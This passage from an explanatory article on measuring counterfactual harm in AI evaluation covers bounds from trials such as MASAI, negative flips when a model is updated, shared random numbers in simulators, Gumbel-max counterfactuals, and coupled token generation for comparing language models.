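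Straitouri and colleagues also assume monotonicity, but theirs concerns the length of the list. Anyone who would pick the correct label from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. Under this assumption, the system can cause a mistake only by removing the correct label. The share of cases in which it does harm is then

P(the person is right alone, and the prediction set omits the correct label).

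We can estimate the probability of harm from people working without the system, provided we know the correct labels. Suppose an expert working alone classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and the system omits the correct label for 5 images, 3 of which she got right. The system then harms her in 3% of cases. If her accuracy with the system is 88%, it must help her in 11% of cases, since the percentage helped minus the percentage harmed equals the gain of 8 points.

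No experiment can fully verify the assumption, because we can't show the same person the same image for the first time with two different lists. The assumption could fail if a shortlist of two similar animals made the expert doubt an answer she would otherwise have given immediately. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker assumption about average accuracy, which an experiment can test. This weaker assumption gives bounds on harm instead of an exact figure.

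They then use a method called conformal risk control to limit how often the system does harm. A threshold controls how many labels the system keeps, and designers test different thresholds on cases with known answers. With n such cases and a limit α on the frequency of harm, they accept a threshold if

(number of harmful cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,000 test cases and a 5% limit, the threshold may produce at most 49 harmful cases. The guarantee holds on average for new cases of the same kind, so it could fail if the system is used on a different population or harder images.

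In data from two studies with human participants, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. A system that keeps every label never causes a mistake, but it doesn't help anyone either. Removing more labels makes the choice easier but eliminates the correct one more often, so the most accurate system can be one that causes some errors.

### What behaviour reveals about a system's own beliefs

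An evaluator may also want to know whether an AI system expects its decisions to harm people. Bellot, Richens and Everitt ask how much an outsider can infer about this from the system's behaviour and its results. They represent the system's beliefs about the world as a structural causal model, which may differ from the true one. The harm the system believes an action causes is then the expected counterfactual harm in its own model.

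Their theorem on harm makes these assumptions:

- A structural causal model can represent the system's decision-making.
- The system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the results of each action match the true outcome statistics.
- Utility is either 0 or 1, and observers can record it.
- Observers know the outcome distribution under every action.

With p0 and p1 again standing for the shares of good outcomes under the default and the action, the harm that the system believes the action causes, written Ω, must satisfy

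max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ Ω ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

The bounds are tight, so a grounded system could assign either drug in the two-treatment example a harm rate of 0 or 20 in every 100 patients.

(The published theorem has different bounds, from max(0, p0 + p1 − 1) to min(p0, p1), which is the range for the share of people who do well under both actions. If everyone survives under both, it gives a harm of 1, although nobody is worse off. For the two drugs it gives 0.3 to 0.5, which doesn't overlap the correct range at all.)

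These are the same bounds that a trial places on actual harm, because grounding requires the system to have the right outcome statistics but leaves the rest of its causal model open. The calculation doesn't use the system's choices. If the system maximises expected survival, its choices add no further information, because it would make the same ones whatever it believed about harm.

We could infer a system's estimates of harm from its choices if we already knew that it was maximising harm-penalised utility with, say, λ = 1. If it gave drug 1, which saves 80% of patients, instead of drug 2, which saves 81%, it must have estimated that drug 2 harms at least one more patient in every hundred. But an observer who sees only the choice can't tell whether the system chose drug 1 to avoid harm or for another reason, such as its lower price.

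When an action lowers the share of good outcomes, the lower bound on harm is above zero, so a grounded system must believe that the action harms some people. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* contains no such result for counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. The range for the system's belief about the difference in how that person would fare always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so behaviour alone can never prove that the system believes its decisions are unfair in this sense.

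Grounding is the most demanding of these assumptions. Bellot and his co-authors consider it reasonable for a system trained by reinforcement learning in the environment concerned, and they show how to relax it. If the system's estimates of the two drugs' survival rates could each be wrong by up to 5 percentage points, the range for its belief about harm would widen from 0–0.2 to 0–0.25. If the system has learned to pursue something other than the recorded outcome, its beliefs about harm may concern a different quantity, and we may be able to infer little about them from the recorded data.

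Even a grounded system can be unpredictable in a new environment. In one of the paper's examples, a medical AI has learned how two treatments affect patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. Doctors then consider using it for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two causal models fit everything the observers have seen. In one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observers therefore can't tell which treatment the AI would choose, even though the question is only about average results and not harm to individuals. A trial in the original population doesn't guarantee good average results after the population changes.

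### What an evaluation report can claim

An evaluation report can give an average effect and a range for harm, provided it names the default action and the assumptions behind each figure. A report on MASAI could state:

AI-supported screening led to 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women than standard double reading (95% confidence interval, 0.7 fewer to 0.3 more). Before allowing for sampling error, between 0 and 1.55 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer that standard reading would have spared them. Both figures rely on randomisation, and the range for harm also assumes that each woman would have had a definite result under standard reading.

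We need to state the last assumption because the same radiologist might notice a tumour one day and miss it on another. As with the sugar pill, we have to decide whether such chance differences count as harm.

AI support was non-inferior on average in the MASAI trial, but it may still have harmed some women. A better average result wouldn't prove that a rival system did less harm, either. If the rival's rate were 1.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women, its rate of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 1.4 per 1,000, which overlaps the range for the MASAI system almost completely. Giving a single figure for harm requires a further assumption, such as monotonicity, and readers can't judge the figure without knowing that assumption.

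Accurate figures can still mislead if the evaluator chooses which ones to publish. Rosenthal proves that, for any treatment, a researcher can select accurate data to disclose that will lead a worst-case decision-maker to choose it. The researcher can do this while leaving only one number about the population undetermined, and knowing the researcher's motives doesn't help the decision-maker. Evaluators can reduce this risk by registering in advance which outcomes and patient characteristics they will report. For the hospital's drug, a commitment to report results by severity would have exposed the problem.

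The default also needs to be explicit because usual practice changes. If AI support replaces standard reading, evaluators might later ask how many women a return to standard reading would harm. The MASAI rates put that number between 0.21 and 1.76 per 1,000, before allowing for sampling error.

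## Cases in which both outcomes can be observed

Each woman in the MASAI trial went through one kind of screening, so nobody could see how she would have fared under the other. But an evaluator can give the same stored mammogram to two systems and check both answers, because whether the image shows a tumour doesn't depend on who reads it. An evaluator can do this for any task in which the decision doesn't change the correct answer, such as naming the animal in a photograph.

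Suppose a hospital's current software classifies 80 of 100 stored scans correctly, and two candidates to replace it each classify 85 correctly.

| Scans out of 100 | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Current software and candidate both right | 80 | 70 |
| Only the current software right | 0 | 10 |
| Only the candidate right | 5 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 5 |

Based on the accuracy figures alone, either candidate could make anywhere from 0 to 15 new errors. Running all three programs on the same scans shows that candidate A makes 0 and the other makes 10. If the current software is the default and only correct answers matter, these new errors are the counterfactual harm. A hospital with any positive harm aversion would choose candidate A, without needing a causal model. The upper and lower bounds on harm are equal because each scan is its own group, in which each program always gives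 the same answer.

However, the evaluator must know the correct answer for every scan. If the hospital does biopsies only on women whom its current software flags, nobody learns which tumours that software missed. A wrong classification also causes no injury until doctors act on it. The patient then receives one course of treatment, and we again can't observe how she would have fared with another. The hospital can therefore count new errors exactly but can know only a range for the deaths they cause.

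### Errors introduced by a model update

Machine-learning researchers call an item a negative flip if the old version of a model gets it right and the new version gets it wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, trace the idea to work on image classifiers and language models in 2021. They define the negative flip rate as a share of the old model's correct answers, whereas counterfactual harm is a share of all scans. Candidate B's negative flip rate is therefore 10/80, or 12.5%, and its counterfactual harm is 10%.

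Sheng and Lu tested five updates of small language models, such as the change from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but every update also introduced errors. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and their replacements failed between 10 and 17 of those, so the flip rate was at least 10/125, or 8%, in every update. On MBPP, a larger set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 121 and 296 problems, and their replacements failed between 17 and 40 of those, so the rate was at least 5.7%. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2025, so the rates for today's largest models may be quite different.

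Avoiding negative flips can mean giving up some of the improvement. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. In three cases they highlight, the better of two warning signals detected between 29% and 40% of the flips, but only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the old model's mistakes largely cancelled the benefit. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for image classifiers that learn new categories. Protecting the old categories can make the model worse at the new ones, so the method adds a training step to limit this. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts the flips that occur when developers replace a retriever, the component that finds documents for a language model.

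Sheng and Lu made each model always pick its most probable next word, so that its answers didn't vary between runs. In ordinary use, chatbots usually choose words partly at random. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.8, and an evaluator compares it with an identical copy. If the two runs are independent, the original is right and the copy wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of questions on average. Replacing the model with an identical copy would then appear to do harm, as the sugar pill did when we imagined rerunning the disease with fresh chance events.

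### Simulators and their random numbers

A simulator lets us hold chance events fixed. Computer programs usually get their randomness from a generator that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. We can therefore run a simulated patient's illness twice, with the same random inputs but different treatments, and see both outcomes.

The pair of outcomes we observe for a patient depends on how the program uses its random numbers. For example, two programs can both simulate a drug that raises survival from 50% to 80%. Each program draws one random number u between 0 and 1 for each patient, and an untreated patient lives if u is below 0.5. A treated patient lives if u is below 0.8 in program 1, but if u is at least 0.2 in program 2.

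| Value of u | Untreated | Treated, program 1 | Treated, program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | lives | lives | dies |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | lives | lives | lives |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | dies | lives | lives |
| 0.8 to 1 | dies | dies | lives |

Both programs produce the same survival rates. In program 1 the drug harms nobody, while in program 2, 20% of all patients would live untreated but die if given the drug. These are the lowest and highest rates of harm that the survival rates allow. If a program drew a new number for each treatment, the drug would harm 10% of patients.

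Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee that each event gets the same random number in both runs. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the example of a program that simulates infections in two people who have no contact. It uses one random number to decide whether person 1 is infected and, if so, a second to set the incubation time. It then uses the next number to decide whether person 2 is infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation step, so person 2 gets a different number than in the run without the vaccine.

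Suppose person 2's risk of infection is 30%. Whenever the vaccine protects person 1, person 2's result changes with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and half of those changes are from uninfected to infected. In those cases, the program would appear to show that vaccinating one person infected a stranger, although the average infection rates would still be correct.

Buffalo and colleagues avoid this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2". The programmer has to decide which events count as the same. For example, a patient might see a different nurse because the usual one is ill. The patient keeps the same random number if the label refers to the appointment, but gets a new one if it refers to the patient and the nurse together. Buffalo and colleagues consider both choices coherent and say no software can make the decision automatically.

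### The Gumbel-max model

With more than two possible outcomes, even the order in which a program lists them can matter. Oberst and Sontag (2019) give an example with four outcomes in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
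| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments with these lengths and picks the outcome whose segment contains u. Suppose the action taken led to outcome 2, so u lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The alternative would have led to outcome 3 if the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and to outcome 4 if they are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. The order doesn't affect any of the probabilities, so no data can show which order is right.

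A switch from outcome 2 to outcome 3 seems odd, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that rules it out, called counterfactual stability. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i under the action taken and p′_i its probability under the alternative. If outcome i occurred, the alternative could have led to outcome j only if

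p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i.

In the example, this ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so outcome 2 can change only to outcome 4.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each outcome j, it draws a separate uniform number u_j and computes g_j = −log(−log u_j). It then picks the outcome with the largest value of log p_j + g_j, which reproduces the required probabilities. To find what the alternative would have done, we keep values of g_j consistent with what happened and replace each p_j with p′_j. In the example, outcome 2 would have stayed the same with probability 0.77 and changed to outcome 4 with probability 0.23.

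Oberst and Sontag prove that when there are only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, the assumption that gives the wrong harm for treatment 2. An objective that uses the Gumbel-max model to calculate a harm penalty is still factual, as is one that uses a copula with a fixed correlation.

Later researchers have tried to depend less on this one model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers decisions made over many steps and notes that bounds covering every compatible causal model are often as wide as 0 to 1 for a single step, and the uncertainty accumulates over steps. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, derive narrower bounds that also allow for error in the estimated probabilities. They do this by assuming counterfactual stability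 and that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case. Their bounds are robust only among models that meet these conditions, and the true model of treatment 2 does not.

### Comparing language models with shared randomness

For a language model, the program is itself the system we want to know about. If we record the random numbers it uses, there can be a definite answer to what it would have written in response to a different prompt. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates alternative versions of student writing by recovering the random numbers behind a text, changing the score requested in the prompt, and rerunning the model with the same numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) points out that such analysis requires specifying the exact causal mechanism.

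Exact repetition can be hard in practice. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because the load on the server varied, which changed how it grouped its calculations.

Evaluators can also give two models the same random numbers. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compared this with independent runs. For questions with known answers, both methods estimate the same average difference in accuracy. If R and R′ are the two models' scores, the variance of the difference is

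Var(R) + Var(R′) − 2 Cov(R, R′),

so sharing random numbers makes the estimate more precise when the models tend to be right on the same draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples when the models were similar. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds the same condition in an economic simulation.

When evaluators instead ask which of two answers is better, sharing random numbers between models can change their ranking. In an example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, three models answer two prompts, and each answer is either better or worse. A model's win rate is how often its answer beats another model's, averaged over opponents and prompts. Ties do not count as wins.

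| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the better answer, prompt 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Chance of the better answer, prompt 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average chance | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| Win rate, independent randomness | 0.1545 | 0.1568 | 0.1623 |
| Win rate, shared randomness | 0.0525 | 0.0225 | 0.0300 |

Model 3 ranks first and model 1 last when the models use independent randomness, but model 1 ranks first when they share randomness. A comparison of models 1 and 3 on prompt 1 shows why. If their draws are independent, model 1 wins with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and loses with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If they share random numbers under a sampler that satisfies counterfactual stability, model 1 never wins, and it loses with probability 0.1.

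Wins minus losses is −0.1 either way, for the same reason that benefit minus harm doesn't depend on the coupling. Ranking the three models by this difference gives the order 1, 3, 2 under both methods, the same as ranking them by average chance of the better answer. The ranking by win rate changes because win rate treats a tie and a loss as equally bad.

In one experiment, Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to 500 questions from six versions of Llama. With independent randomness, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it tied for first place, with win rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With shared randomness, the rates were 0.367 and 0.356, and only the original model ranked first. The other four models kept their places.

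Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that an apparent advantage under independent randomness may not be genuine. But shared randomness is not a neutral standard either, because there are many ways to share it, called couplings. Mahale compared several on artificial distributions over 32 possible words. When two distributions had 82% of their probability in common, the best coupling made both choose the same word 82% of the time. Dividing an interval among the words in a fixed order gave 41%, and sorting the words by probability first gave 8.6%. Mahale warns that these figures are illustrative, and in another test sorting increased agreement. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) also notes that what pairwise judging measures can depend on the coupling. Evaluators who report win rates should therefore say which coupling they used, or report wins minus losses, which doesn't require one.

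Using the same seed for different questions creates a separate problem. In a test of Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that sharing a seed pushed all the answers in a run towards the same letters. The shares of A, B, C and D varied 11.8 times as much between runs as they did after each question's answers were shuffled across runs. With independent draws, the ratio was 1.03. Each answer on its own still followed the model's distribution.

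### From a simulator to the world it imitates

When a simulator imitates patients, its random numbers don't correspond to anything we can record in a hospital. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) discusses digital twins, computer replicas of individuals that researchers can run with and without a treatment. Researchers can compare the simulated outcomes with real ones in each arm of a trial. If both simulated survival rates are within 1 percentage point of the true ones, the simulated average effect is off by at most 2 points. But the simulated harm can be off by 20 points when both rates are exactly right, as programs 1 and 2 show. Laudy concludes that the probability of harm always depends on an assumption about how the two outcomes are related.

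A simulator can support a claim about harm if there is separate evidence for its mechanism. Suppose blood tests showed how many patients are robust, how many are allergic to treatment 2, and how many are both, and laboratory work showed that the allergy is fatal. A simulator built on those facts would put the harm of treatment 2 at 10%, and other researchers could check each part of the calculation. If a simulator were fitted only to survival rates, its harm figure would depend on how its programmer used the random numbers.

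A simulator can also be wrong about average outcomes. Oberst and Sontag generated records of 1,000 imaginary patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They removed the data on glucose and diabetes, then used the rest to build a model of the disease and train a treatment policy. Standard estimates suggested that the new policy was better than the one that had treated the patients, but it was actually worse.

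With the Gumbel-max assumption added, the model implied that 10% of the 1,000 patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. Examining one of these patients showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while her glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactual was false for her, but it helped reveal the model's error.

Designers who train an AI agent in a simulator can penalise harm directly, because they can run each simulated patient under both actions. Suppose they choose harm-penalised utility with λ = 2 and no treatment as the default. In program 1, the drug raises utility by 0.3, so the agent learns to give it. In program 2, the drug changes utility by 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1, so the agent learns to withhold it. Both programs would match a real trial of the drug exactly, but the two agents would treat the same hospital's patients differently because the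 programs differ in one line of code.
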